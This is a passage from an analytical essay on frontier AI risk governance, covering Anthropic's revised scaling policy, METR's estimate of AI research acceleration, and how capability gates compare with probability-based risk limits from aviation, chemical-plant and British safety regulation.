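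Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 of July, still has thresholds, which cover help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones that could match or exceed the damage of COVID-19, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. For each threshold, one column lists what Anthropic plans to do itself and another lists what it recommends for the whole industry. At each one, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety. For known weapons, they should argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using the model or stealing it.

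This puts likelihood back into the rule, though without a number. If the yearly chance of such an attack rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1.5 in 10,000, it is unclear under the policy whether that is significant. Readers could at least compare the old safeguard lists with what the company had done.

Anthropic also commits to explaining, in each Risk Report, whether the benefits of its models justify the risks it has identified. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. This *risk-benefit determination* is an overall judgment with no fixed formula for weighing benefit against harm, so a high risk in one area doesn't necessarily stop a model that is very useful elsewhere.

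Anthropic says the rewrite no longer binds it to the full set of safeguards because of a collective action problem. Total risk depends on all developers, and if a careful one paused while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not arisen yet, but because it could, the company commits to the industry-wide recommendations only in certain cases that depend on what competitors do. It says the standard is now an argument instead of a list because lists of controls for future abilities turned out to be overly rigid, and because it can't yet say in detail which tests or safeguards will be right.

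Critics dispute whether earlier readers could have expected the competitor exception. In the LessWrong forum discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one side says that if-then commitments were always meant to work through policy, and that past writing on them discussed escape clauses. The other side quotes a definition under which a developer will, if needed, delay deployment or development until the safeguards are ready. They argue that an unstated condition about what other groups were doing would be odd.

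The critics have the better reading of that sentence, but the collective action problem is real whatever anybody promised in 2023. Promising to stop alone may be a mistake, but the problem doesn't justify being vague about when a stop would be right. Anthropic could have kept precise conditions and said that it would follow them only if its competitors did. The rigidity argument is stronger here, because a list of controls written in 2023 for the models of 2026 could easily have required the wrong things. Without such a list, though, somebody has to decide whether an argument is strong. Anthropic thinks that third parties should ideally do this for all frontier developers, and says that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

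### The AI research threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows that a gate can be hard to apply even when the developer has excellent data. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The threshold also counts as met if AI progress accelerates dramatically. This requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress in overall AI abilities at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and twice the fastest extended rate it has seen without them. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

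"Double" has a technical meaning in the policy. If a normal year brings three times as much compute and algorithms three times as efficient, the effective scale-up is ninefold. Two such years in one make

$$9^2=81$$

so an 81-fold scale-up counts as double progress. A reader who merely doubled nine would get 18, which corresponds to a rate of only

$$\frac{\log 18}{\log 9}\approx 1.3$$

times normal. Nor does doubling the productivity of researchers count, since twice the input doesn't necessarily give twice the progress.

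Anthropic revised this definition twice after February. In version 3.1, in April, it clarified that the doubling applied to progress, not researchers. In version 3.4, it addressed what happens when AI tools only make up for a slowdown. Suppose the rate of progress would have halved without AI tools because other sources of improvement were running out, and the tools restored the old rate. AI would then have doubled the rate relative to no AI, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because the trend might just continue at the old rate. The threshold is meant to identify the start of dramatic *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems at a growing speed. The company concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

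In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided an outside measurement based on extensive internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company and conducted about fifteen interviews. They used Anthropic's version of a public index that combines many benchmarks, and estimated that scores since October 2025 had grown at 1.9 times the rate of the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

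A threshold of 2 falls in the middle of that uncertainty. If 1.9 is the median of a distribution with those limits, the chance that the true figure is 2 or more is very roughly 40%. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Counting only that share of the extra speed would give

$$1+0.8\times 0.9=1.72$$

but the policy asks only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part, so it doesn't say whether this adjustment is appropriate.

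The same figures can put a model on either side of the gate, depending on the standard of proof. Anthropic's August Risk Report put the acceleration below a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports METR's calculation that figures in the report's private version implied 1.97. METR found it plausible that the July models had crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. A rule that applied whenever a crossing was plausible would therefore have taken effect in July, while a rule that required a crossing to be more likely than not would not yet have applied.

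Likelihood still enters a capability gate, because someone must decide how sure to be that a model has the capability, even though nobody estimates the chance of harm. A developer with 40% credence that a model has crossed a threshold can truthfully say both that it can't rule this out and that it probably hasn't happened. The developer could state the required confidence in advance, for example by treating a threshold as crossed once its credence passes 10%. Anthropic's terms "plausible" and "expect" don't specify a required confidence.

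### From expectation to action

On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic declared in an amendment to its stock market listing prospectus that the threshold had been met. It based this on its expectations for future models and its "overall rate of progress", and not on anything it had already seen current models do. A day earlier, in the system card for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where research is heading.

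It is good that the rule allows expectations, because benchmark scores measure research that has already happened. If a model comes out six months after the work that made it possible, and research is running at twice the normal pace, the company has made another normal year's progress by the time the scores arrive. Anthropic warned investors in an October filing that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards, and added in a November filing that this had happened before.

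The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check a forecast as they can check a test. Forecasts for future models were among the evidence that Anthropic had METR leave out. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of not helping other developers accelerate. Anthropic doesn't say in its filing which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. Here the company reached the less convenient conclusion, so the secrecy is less worrying than if it had announced that it expected no such acceleration. But a company could also use a forecast to conclude that a threshold hasn't been met, and the public would have no more evidence for checking that conclusion.

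Crossing the gate didn't require a halt. Under the policy, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical AI development with a system it calls "eyes on everything", assess its models' alignment systematically, get better at finding weaknesses in its safeguards, and report on all this with outside review. Some of this work was under way long before the crossing, with the security projects launched by April. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met its safeguard-testing goal on 6 October, almost three months early, by comparing an automated system with the results of bug bounties for its biological weapons filters.

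The standard in the industry-wide column is much higher. A developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that even teams backed by top-tier states, and insiders including its own chief executive, will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting that standard unilaterally. An outsider who knew only that a model had crossed the threshold could therefore infer which projects the company planned to pursue, but not that anything had to stop.

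Anthropic did slow down, but by a separate decision. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) and described some steps the company had taken voluntarily. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), Anthropic had delayed the pre-training of its next model from November to January, pushed back the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused general releases of new ones. It had also moved staff to security and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the delay was mainly meant to protect the model weights and improve alignment, and that Amodei denied any incident had prompted it.

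Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. This addresses the danger behind the research threshold more directly than anything in the company's column of the policy, but it is shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei himself recommended, as The Straits Times notes. The mathematician Olle Häggström, a critic of the race to build more powerful AI, found the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for argument's sake that six more generations of models would be enough for runaway progress. Waiting 14 days for each would add 84 days, compared with about a year to a year and a half under Amodei's recommendation. Even 84 days slightly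 overstates the effect, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

Anthropic calls the waiting period an experiment, may lengthen it, and is preparing a further policy. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company's October roadmap treats the speed of research separately from safeguards for individual models. That separation makes sense because a gate on each model does little to control how fast new models arrive. The research threshold was an attempt to control that speed with such a gate.

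### What a test of ability can't measure

The case for gates is strongest when the probability of harm is hard to estimate. A developer can test a model's capabilities now, repeat the test on the next model and have an outside laboratory check the result, but there may never be enough data to estimate the probability of B's catastrophe well. A gate also doesn't require agreement on how many deaths equal a billion dollars in damage, and it can be written down before the developer has a finished product and a launch date to protect.

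But the harm that an ability adds depends on more than the ability. Let *N* be the number of attacks that people attempt in a year, Δ*q* the increase in each attack's chance of success because of the model, and *D* the deaths per successful attack. If the model leaves the number of attempts and the death toll unchanged, the added expected harm is

$$\Delta H=N\times\Delta q\times D$$

Tests of a model can inform an estimate of Δ*q*. They are silent on *N* and mostly silent on *D*.

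This makes it easy to set gates at very different levels of risk without noticing. Suppose a company gates any model that would double an attacker's chance of success, in both biology and cybersecurity. In biology, there are 5 attempts a year, the model raises the chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, and a success kills a million people. The model therefore adds 500 expected deaths a year. In cybersecurity, there are 2,000 attempts a year, the model raises the chance from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, and a success kills 10 people, so the model adds 20 expected deaths a year. A model that just reaches the biological threshold adds 25 times as many expected deaths as one that just reaches the cybersecurity threshold, even though the two thresholds are worded the same.

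The risk at each gate can also change while the test score stays the same. If a health service builds a vaccine stockpile that halves the toll, the biological figure falls from 500 to 250. If instead the company opens the model to many more people and attempts rise from 5 to 50, the figure rises to 5,000. Some frameworks account for this. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI applies only to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and Google considers the scale of a release when it judges residual risk. These additions make the rule more accurate, but they reintroduce the estimates that a pure ability test avoids.

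Another problem is that gates have sharp cutoffs. Progress at 1.97 times the normal rate is almost as dangerous as progress at 2 times, but a gate set at 2 can impose a whole list of duties only on the latter. Google addresses this with lower tracked levels and with alert thresholds that call for a closer look before a model reaches a critical level. Anthropic says that earlier thresholds with milder requirements may be sensible for automated research. Adding thresholds makes the jump in duties at each one smaller, and with enough of them a set of gates begins to resemble a scale of risk.

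Leaving a harm off the list has more serious consequences than setting a threshold at the wrong level. OpenAI, Google and Meta all gate cyberattack abilities, but Anthropic's four thresholds don't cover them. Each company judged severity when it drew up its list, and later test results can't correct an omission because companies don't run gate tests for harms they left out.

### Setting the gate from a risk limit

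In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argue that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because they directly specify how much risk is too much, but that nobody can yet evaluate them reliably. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. Their example of a risk threshold is a limit on how many percentage points a model may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

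The calculation can be simple. Suppose a regulator decides that no model may add more than 1 in a million to the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people. Analysts think that 10 groups attempt such an attack each year, and that each has a 1 in 10 million chance of success without the model. If *q* is a group's chance with the model, then for probabilities this small the limit is approximately

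$$10\left(q-\frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}\right)\le\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

so *q* can be at most 2 in 10 million. The gate belongs where the model doubles a group's chance. Experts, or trials in which volunteers attempt harmless versions of the tasks, would then have to establish which test score corresponds to a doubling, and the company would put the threshold somewhat below that score. From then on its staff would only have to run the test.

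Working backwards like this also shows when a gate has gone out of date. With 100 groups instead of 10, the same limit would allow each group's chance to rise by only 10%, so the company would need a stricter gate even though neither the model nor the test had changed. If the company used the same limit for biology and cybersecurity, it could also see and close the 25-fold gap between the two thresholds.

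This proposal relies on risk estimates, even though their unreliability is part of the case for it. A company that can't tell whether a model adds 1 in a million to the chance of a catastrophe can't tell which test score corresponds to that increase either. The calculation above depends on the number of groups and their chance of success, and both are guesses. The reply has to be that unreliable estimates do less damage when they are used to set thresholds. Analysts can make them once, without a launch date approaching, and publish them for others to criticise. Errors that affect every domain alike also matter less when the aim is to make the gates consistent with one another. This reply is partly convincing, but a wrong guess is harder to notice once it has been converted into a test score, so the company would have to keep the calculation on file and redo it regularly.

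Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung regard regulators as the most legitimate body to set the underlying limit, and think risk thresholds should play a more direct role if estimates become more reliable. Campos and colleagues have since built on the idea with a framework that starts from a risk tolerance and derives from it the measurable capability indicators a company should watch and the safeguards to match them. SaferAI's models of cybercrime also build on it, and supply part of the missing link between capability and risk by relating benchmark scores to changes in expected damage.

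Company policy has moved much less. OpenAI and xAI each give a figure for severe harm, which for xAI is a hundred deaths, but neither gives the probability that a risk threshold also needs. Google's "expected harm at severe scale" has the right form but no number. Anthropic has instead kept its capability thresholds and replaced the fixed safeguards attached to them with arguments. Its policy was still at version 3.4 when the company last updated the policy's web page on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026), more than three weeks after it declared the research threshold met.

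## Probability limits that tighten as severity rises

A company that says how many deaths it counts as severe could turn that figure into a risk threshold by adding the highest probability it will accept. If it does this at several levels of severity and allows less at each step up, it has a rule between the product and the gate. With *S* again standing for the year's total harm, a release passes if

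$$P(S\ge s)\le L(s)\quad\text{for every } s$$

where the limit *L* falls as *s* rises. Each limit works on its own, as a gate does, so a model that almost never kills a hundred people earns no allowance for killing a million. But the developer still has to estimate probabilities, as it would for a product. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung observe that risk thresholds in other industries seem to consist of several pairs of likelihood and severity much more often than of a single value such as an expected harm.

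### Aviation's ladder

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) applies the rule to the systems of large aircraft. Under the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which is binding, a failure must be less probable the worse its effects would be. The accompanying guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), adds numbers:

| Failure | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight-hour |
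|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The bottom figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one in a million flight-hours and blamed roughly 10% of them on aircraft systems. Checking that all possible system failures together stayed below that 10% was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic ones and gave each an equal share:

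$$\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}\times\frac{1}{10}\times\frac{1}{100}=\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$$

The one-in-a-billion limit therefore comes from dividing an overall allowable accident rate by a number that was a guess. The FAA has kept the limit because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service.

A limit of one failure in a billion hours is too low to check by observation. Being 95% confident that a failure is rarer than that would require about 3 billion flight hours without one, which would take a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, about a thousand years. Engineers instead estimate the rate by multiplying the failure rates of parts. If a system fails once in 10,000 hours and its backup once in 100,000, both fail together once in a billion hours, provided that no single cause can disable both.

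The FAA doesn't rely on this arithmetic alone. It also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophic one, and a manufacturer has to assume that any one part will fail during a flight "regardless of its probability". Failures that the manufacturer can't show to be independent count as one. The exceptions are narrow. For example, a manufacturer may disregard a failure if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that it wouldn't happen, but may not use a probability calculation to argue this.

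A similar check applies to hidden failures, which can go unnoticed for several flights. Suppose a hidden failure has a probability of 1 in a million, and a second failure, with a probability of 1 in 1,000 per hour, would then bring the aircraft down. The product is 1 in a billion, which meets the limit. The design still breaks the rule, because once the hidden failure has happened, the remaining chance of catastrophe must be no more than about 1 in 100,000 per hour. This means a very reliable first part can't make up for a weak second one. Aviation therefore uses a probability limit and a gate together, even though it has some of the best failure data of any industry.

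The ladder would still suit AI poorly, because it sets no stricter limits for accidents that kill more than two people. If a model in continuous use counts as one aircraft in constant flight, the limit of 1 in a billion per hour is about 1 in 114,000 a year. Release B (a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a million deaths) exceeds that by only 14%, well within the factor of three that the FAA accepts as close enough. C exceeds it 114-fold and A about 11,000-fold. Aviation can do without stricter limits for higher death tolls because an aircraft holds a few hundred people, but an AI regulator would need several.

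### Limits drawn as a line

Regulators of chemical plants, whose accidents can kill people far outside the fence, often replace the rungs with a continuous line. They plot the yearly frequency *F* of accidents that kill *N* or more people against *N*, usually on logarithmic scales. This is an *F-N curve*. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter in a Dutch engineering textbook, gives the usual form of the limit:

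$$F(N)\le\frac{C}{N^{\alpha}}$$

The constant *C* sets the height of the line and α sets its steepness. With α = 1, a slope of −1 on the logarithmic plot, the permitted frequency falls tenfold for each tenfold increase in deaths. The limit on frequency times deaths is therefore the same at every severity, and A, B and C all lie on one line. With α = 2, the permitted frequency falls a hundredfold for the same increase, which reflects an aversion to large accidents.

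A line with slope −2 through A, which has a 1 in 10 chance of 100 deaths, allows a 1 in 100,000 chance of 10,000 deaths and a 1 in a billion chance of a million. C's probability is 100 times the limit and B's is 10,000 times the limit. To comply, B's developer would have to cut the expected harm from 10 deaths a year to 0.001, while A could go ahead unchanged.

A slope of −1 is equivalent to a ceiling on the product only for a release that can go wrong in one way. Consider a model whose curve runs exactly along the line from 100 deaths to a million. The area under it, which is the expected harm, comes to

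$$10+\int_{100}^{1{,}000{,}000}\frac{10}{s}\,ds\approx 102$$

deaths a year, ten times the figure for A, B or C. Continuing the line to 8 billion deaths would bring it to about 192. With slope −2 the same calculation gives 20 deaths a year, and extending the line hardly changes that. A steep line therefore also caps the average, which a line with slope −1 can't do when the tail is heavy.

The Dutch line for industrial sites has slope −2 and starts at 1 in 1,000 a year for one death. TU Delft explains the steepness by public aversion to large accidents, but the textbook also describes a statistical route to it. A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences proposed limiting not the expected number of deaths but that number plus three standard deviations:

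$$E(N)+3\,\sigma(N)\le 100\,\beta$$

The policy factor β (beta) depends on how voluntary the risk is and how much people benefit from taking it. It is 100 for mountain climbing, 1 for driving a car and 0.01 for living near a factory. The left-hand side is 100 for A, 958 for C and 9,497 for B, so only A passes at β = 1. For a rare accident with probability *p* that kills *N* people, the standard deviation of the number of deaths is roughly *N* times the square root of *p*, so capping it means capping *p* times *N* squared, which is a line with slope −2. With β = 0.03 and the national total spread over 1,000 independent sites, this gives exactly the Dutch industrial line.

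### Three bands in Britain

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses two boundaries for risk instead of a single line between acceptable and unacceptable. It developed this approach in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* and later extended it to other industries. According to HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is unacceptable whatever the benefits, apart from exceptional cases. A yearly risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the boundaries, people may tolerate a risk for its benefits, but whoever creates it must keep it "as low as reasonably practicable".

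That phrase means that a company must adopt a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, was written for sites with major accident hazards and valued preventing a death at about £1.65 million in 2008. It mentioned a suggestion that costs of up to ten times the benefit could still be proportionate when a risk is close to the upper boundary. A safeguard that cut B's expected harm by 9 deaths a year would be worth about £15 million a year, so its developer might have to spend nearly £150 million a year on it. This rule gives a company a reason to keep reducing risk after it has met the limit, which neither a ceiling nor a gate does.

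HSE's limits on individual risk do almost nothing to constrain a technology that exposes everybody. The 1 in 800 million yearly chance of death under A, B or C is far inside the broadly acceptable band. A model could kill an average of 8,000 people a year worldwide before the yearly risk to each person reached 1 in a million. HSE has a separate criterion for accidents at a major industrial site, under which a chance of more than 1 in 5,000 a year of killing 50 or more people is intolerable. HSE took the figure from the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements.

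The criterion is a single point, and much depends on how a regulator extends it. Here are the three releases under four limits:

| Limit | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| British point, the same for any toll of 50 or more | 500 times over | 20 times under | 5 times over |
| British point, extended with slope −1 | 1,000 times over | 1,000 times over | 1,000 times over |
| Slope −2 through A | On the line | 10,000 times over | 100 times over |
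| Dutch industrial line | 1 million times over | 10 billion times over | 100 million times over |

HSE's withdrawn guidance assumed a slope of −1. On the top row, B passes even though it could kill a million people, which is the same fault that aviation's ladder has. The Dutch line would allow B's event at most once in a quadrillion years, and no evidence could show that a model meets that limit. Neither country designed its limit for anything like AI. HSE warns that its criterion may not even apply to burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums.

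### How far apart countries are

For an accident that kills 50 people, the British criterion allows a probability of 1 in 5,000 a year and the Dutch line allows 1 in 2.5 million, a 500-fold difference between neighbouring countries with similar chemical plants. TÜV Rheinland's *Societal risk criteria* finds that regulators' upper limits span a factor of more than 100, and calls the Dutch limit so restrictive that its merits are questionable. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency (2009), however, saw European practice converging on the same numbers as the Dutch line, which would make Britain a large exception.

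Practice also varies within countries. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung mention that American oil and gas facilities face stricter thresholds near schools, hospitals and prisons. *How safe is safe enough?* contrasts Dutch industrial limits, which give extra weight to deaths in large accidents, with Dutch cost-benefit analyses for flood defences, which count every death equally.

These limits are often not strict. A Dutch authority may approve a site above the line if it gives reasons, and must also justify approving one below it. Under its now-withdrawn guidance, HSE's policy was not to enforce reductions in a risk that was high only for society as a whole. The Netherlands has since moved away from the curve. *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid omgevingsveiligheid en de omgevingswet*, from the Dutch public safety institute NIPV, reports that an evaluation found the curve a poor match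 for how officials and citizens experience risk. Planners now look mainly at the areas that a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could reach, though they must still consider the chance of ten or more deaths. This approach puts more emphasis on severity and less on likelihood, much as a gate does.

### Averaging the worst outcomes

A probability limit at one severity doesn't distinguish an event that just reaches that severity from one far beyond it. *Conditional value at risk*, a measure from finance, addresses this by averaging the harm over a chosen fraction *q* of the worst outcomes. International banking rules use it, under the name expected shortfall, for the worst 2.5% of trading losses. For a release with a single possible event of probability *p* and severity *s*, it is

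$$\text{CVaR}_q=s\times\min\left(1,\frac{p}{q}\right)$$

A regulator could set a ceiling on the result. The three releases score as follows, in deaths:

| Outcomes averaged | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Worst 1 in 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Worst 1 in 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Worst 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Worst 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 1 million | 10,000 |

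B and C tie over the worst 1% of years because both events are so rare that most of those years still have no deaths. The score is then the expected harm divided by 0.01, and the expected harm is the same for both. A regulator who used the banks' 2.5% cut-off would get 400 for both and couldn't tell from the scores that one could kill a hundred times as many people as the other. The scores differ only when the cut-off is below 1 in 1,000.

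The choice of cut-off largely determines how strictly the measure treats severe outcomes, much as the slope does on an F-N line. A regulator worried about B has to choose a cut-off near 1 in 100,000, but an average over such rare outcomes depends on the probabilities that are hardest to estimate. The measure is more useful for comparing two versions of a model at several cut-offs than for setting a single ceiling.

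### Whether steep limits save lives

Suppose B's developer cuts the chance of B's event to 1 in 100 million a year, which lowers its expected harm to 0.01 deaths a year. The slope −2 line through A still rules out B, because the limit at B's severity is 1 in a billion, and still permits A, whose expected harm is 10 deaths a year. If the public will use one model or the other, applying this limit leaves them with A, which is expected to kill a thousand times as many people as B.

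Steep limits can also misdirect money. If C's event had a 1 in 10,000 chance, ten times the limit, reducing it to the limit would save 0.9 expected lives a year. If the same money could halve the probability of A's accident, it would save 5, but A already complies, so its developer has no duty to spend anything. HSE's withdrawn guidance said recent research had questioned explicit aversion to large accidents, and told inspectors to judge sites by expected deaths instead.

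A defender of the steep line can reply that a million deaths at once also destroy the institutions that survivors depend on. The same argument supports raising deaths to a power before multiplying by probability. But a slope of −2 requires a high power. For a release with one possible event, that slope is equivalent to squaring the number of deaths, so killing a million people counts as 100 million times as bad as killing a hundred. With a power of 1.2, it would be only about 63,000 times as bad.

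Doubt about the estimates is a better reason for a limit steeper than −1. An insurer could know the chance of A's accident to within a factor of two, while an estimate for B could easily be a hundred times too low. A regulator might therefore start with the slope −1 line through A, which allows 1 in 100,000 at a million deaths, and require a hundredfold safety margin at that severity. This would lower the limit to 1 in 10 million, giving a slope of about −1.5. That limit is still a hundred times more lenient than slope −2, and the regulator could relax it if the estimates improved.

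### Proposals for AI

The workshop memo by Caputo and colleagues defines its risk tiers by expected harm, but the tiers could also work as probability limits. A developer would assign a model to a tier, such as "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" or "unacceptable", at several points between planning its training and customers using it. If no safeguards could bring the model down to an acceptable tier, the developer shouldn't deploy it. Regulators could learn how much risk society will accept by surveying the people affected or by inferring it from the risks people already take.

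Caputo and colleagues think cybersecurity is the best place to start. Organisations already report incidents, and minor harms will probably appear before major ones, because attackers can break into weak systems before strong ones. For dangers that are too uncertain to quantify, they would base the tiers on scenarios. The developer describes a disaster in detail, then makes the full disaster the top tier and partial versions the lower tiers. If that also fails, the developer bases the tiers on capabilities. This order is sensible, but for the worst harms, developers would probably end up with the capability gates that companies already have. Caputo and colleagues say that the severity of losing control of an AI system is hard to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so much.

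Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, would set limits for a broader range of harms, including manipulation, discrimination and socioeconomic disruption as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of oversight. They advise developers and governments to match the likelihood of each intolerable outcome to its possible severity, compare any increase with a suitable baseline, and leave a margin of safety. They don't offer a standard severity scale or definitive probabilities. A scale that covered both discrimination and pandemics would need some way to compare them, which separate limits were supposed to avoid, so it would be simpler to give each kind of harm its own scale.

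The main objection to all such proposals is that AI lacks aviation's failure data. Raman and colleagues accept much of this objection, writing that estimates for rare catastrophes may give a very broad plausible range instead of a clear line. Even in aviation, the FAA finds component data too imprecise for accurate estimates and doesn't consider it feasible to quantify crew errors. It has found no way to calculate probabilities for emergency exits and lighting, because too many things can lead to an evacuation, so it requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. Most AI misuse depends on what people decide to do, which is at least as hard to quantify as a pilot's mistakes. A regulator that followed the FAA's example would therefore set numerical limits for some AI harms and require safeguards for others.

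Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung reply that a limit can be useful before anyone can measure risk well. Once a company writes down how much risk is too much, its managers can't persuade themselves before a launch that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable. The limit can also guide the choice of safeguards, which is how American nuclear regulators use risk thresholds. Raman and colleagues similarly argue for thresholds that are "good, not perfect" and err on the side of safety.

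A regulator can reach a decision from even a broad range of estimates if it says in advance which summary of the range, such as the mean, has to meet the limit. The analysts who gave 90% credence to a 1 in a million yearly chance of a million deaths and 10% to a 1 in 1,000 chance have a mean estimate of about 1 in 10,000. Under a limit of 1 in 100,000, the model fails by a factor of ten. It would pass if new evidence reduced their credence in the higher figure to 0.9%, so the developer knows how much doubt its research or safeguards would have to remove.

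## Putting the worst outcomes first: lexical orderings

Once a model meets a probability limit, the remaining chance of catastrophe no longer affects the decision. A regulator may want that chance to always count, believing that no benefit elsewhere could justify any increase in it. That regulator needs a *lexical ordering*, which ranks options on the most important consideration and uses the next one only to break ties. Dictionaries sort words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. The philosopher John Rawls coined the term for a way to reconcile competing principles of justice.

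Suppose every release has a list of harms *h*, with the most important first. Release X ranks above release Y if

$$h_i(X)<h_i(Y)\ \text{for some } i,\quad\text{and}\quad h_j(X)=h_j(Y)\ \text{for every } j<i$$

A regulator might compare A, B and C on three lines:

| In order of importance | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a million deaths or more | 0 | 1 in 100,000 | 0 |
| Yearly chance of 10,000 deaths or more | 0 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
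| Expected deaths a year | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A and C tie on the first line, and A is better on the second, so A ranks above C. B ranks last because it is worse than both on the first line, even though it is better than C on the second.

Now suppose A's accident became certain, so that A killed 100 people every year. Its expected harm would be ten times B's. Over a decade, A would kill 1,000 people, while B would have a 99.99% chance of killing nobody. A would still rank above B, because a lexical ordering allows no offsets, unlike the car industry's Action Priority table.

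An ordering also differs from a gate. If B's developer cut the chance of its event to 1 in 2 million, B would pass a limit of 1 in a million and the regulator could consider its other merits, but the ordering would still rank B last. A gate can also reject every model on offer, which an ordering can do only if releasing nothing is one of the options it ranks. If releasing nothing adds no chance of a million deaths, it ranks above every release that adds any, however useful. A model could rank above it only by preventing more catastrophes than it causes, for instance by detecting natural epidemics early.

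### Giving up continuity

Lexical orderings break one of the conditions behind expected-utility theory, the *continuity axiom*. If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, the axiom requires some gamble between X and Z that is exactly as good as Y. Let X be a year without deaths, Y a year with 100 certain deaths, and Z a year with a million. Someone who counts expected deaths is indifferent between Y and the gamble when the chance *p* of the million deaths satisfies

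$$p\times 1{,}000{,}000=100$$

which gives 1 in 10,000. Under the ordering there is no such point. The gamble is worse than 100 certain deaths at odds of 1 in a trillion, and it becomes better only when the chance reaches zero.

A lexical ordering that breaks continuity can still satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's other axioms. The philosopher Martin Smith notes in *How to Model Lexical Priority* that averages can still represent such preferences. Each outcome gets a list of utilities instead of a single number, and the decision-maker averages each place on the list separately. Independence is one of the remaining axioms, so a regulator with a lexical ordering doesn't have to abandon a plan after the coin has landed.

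A list also works better than the obvious alternative of calling the worst outcome infinitely bad, because infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity. Smith describes a doctor choosing among three medicines that would each cure a fatal disease but might kill the patient, with probabilities of 20%, 1% and far less than 1%. If death is treated as infinitely bad, all three medicines are equally bad and the doctor may give any of them, whereas a list requires the doctor to give the safest.

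There is a serious case for dropping continuity when an outcome is irreversible or ends all later choice. The axiom assumes that a good enough chance of something better can make up for any loss. After an accident that kills a hundred people, a society can compensate the families, correct its rules and reconsider the technology. If humanity died out or permanently lost control to its machines, nobody could do any of this, and every other goal would be lost too. People have made similar arguments about the environment. *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* proposes a quantitative version of the precautionary principle for harms such as catastrophic climate change, in reply to an influential treatment that seemed to rule one out.

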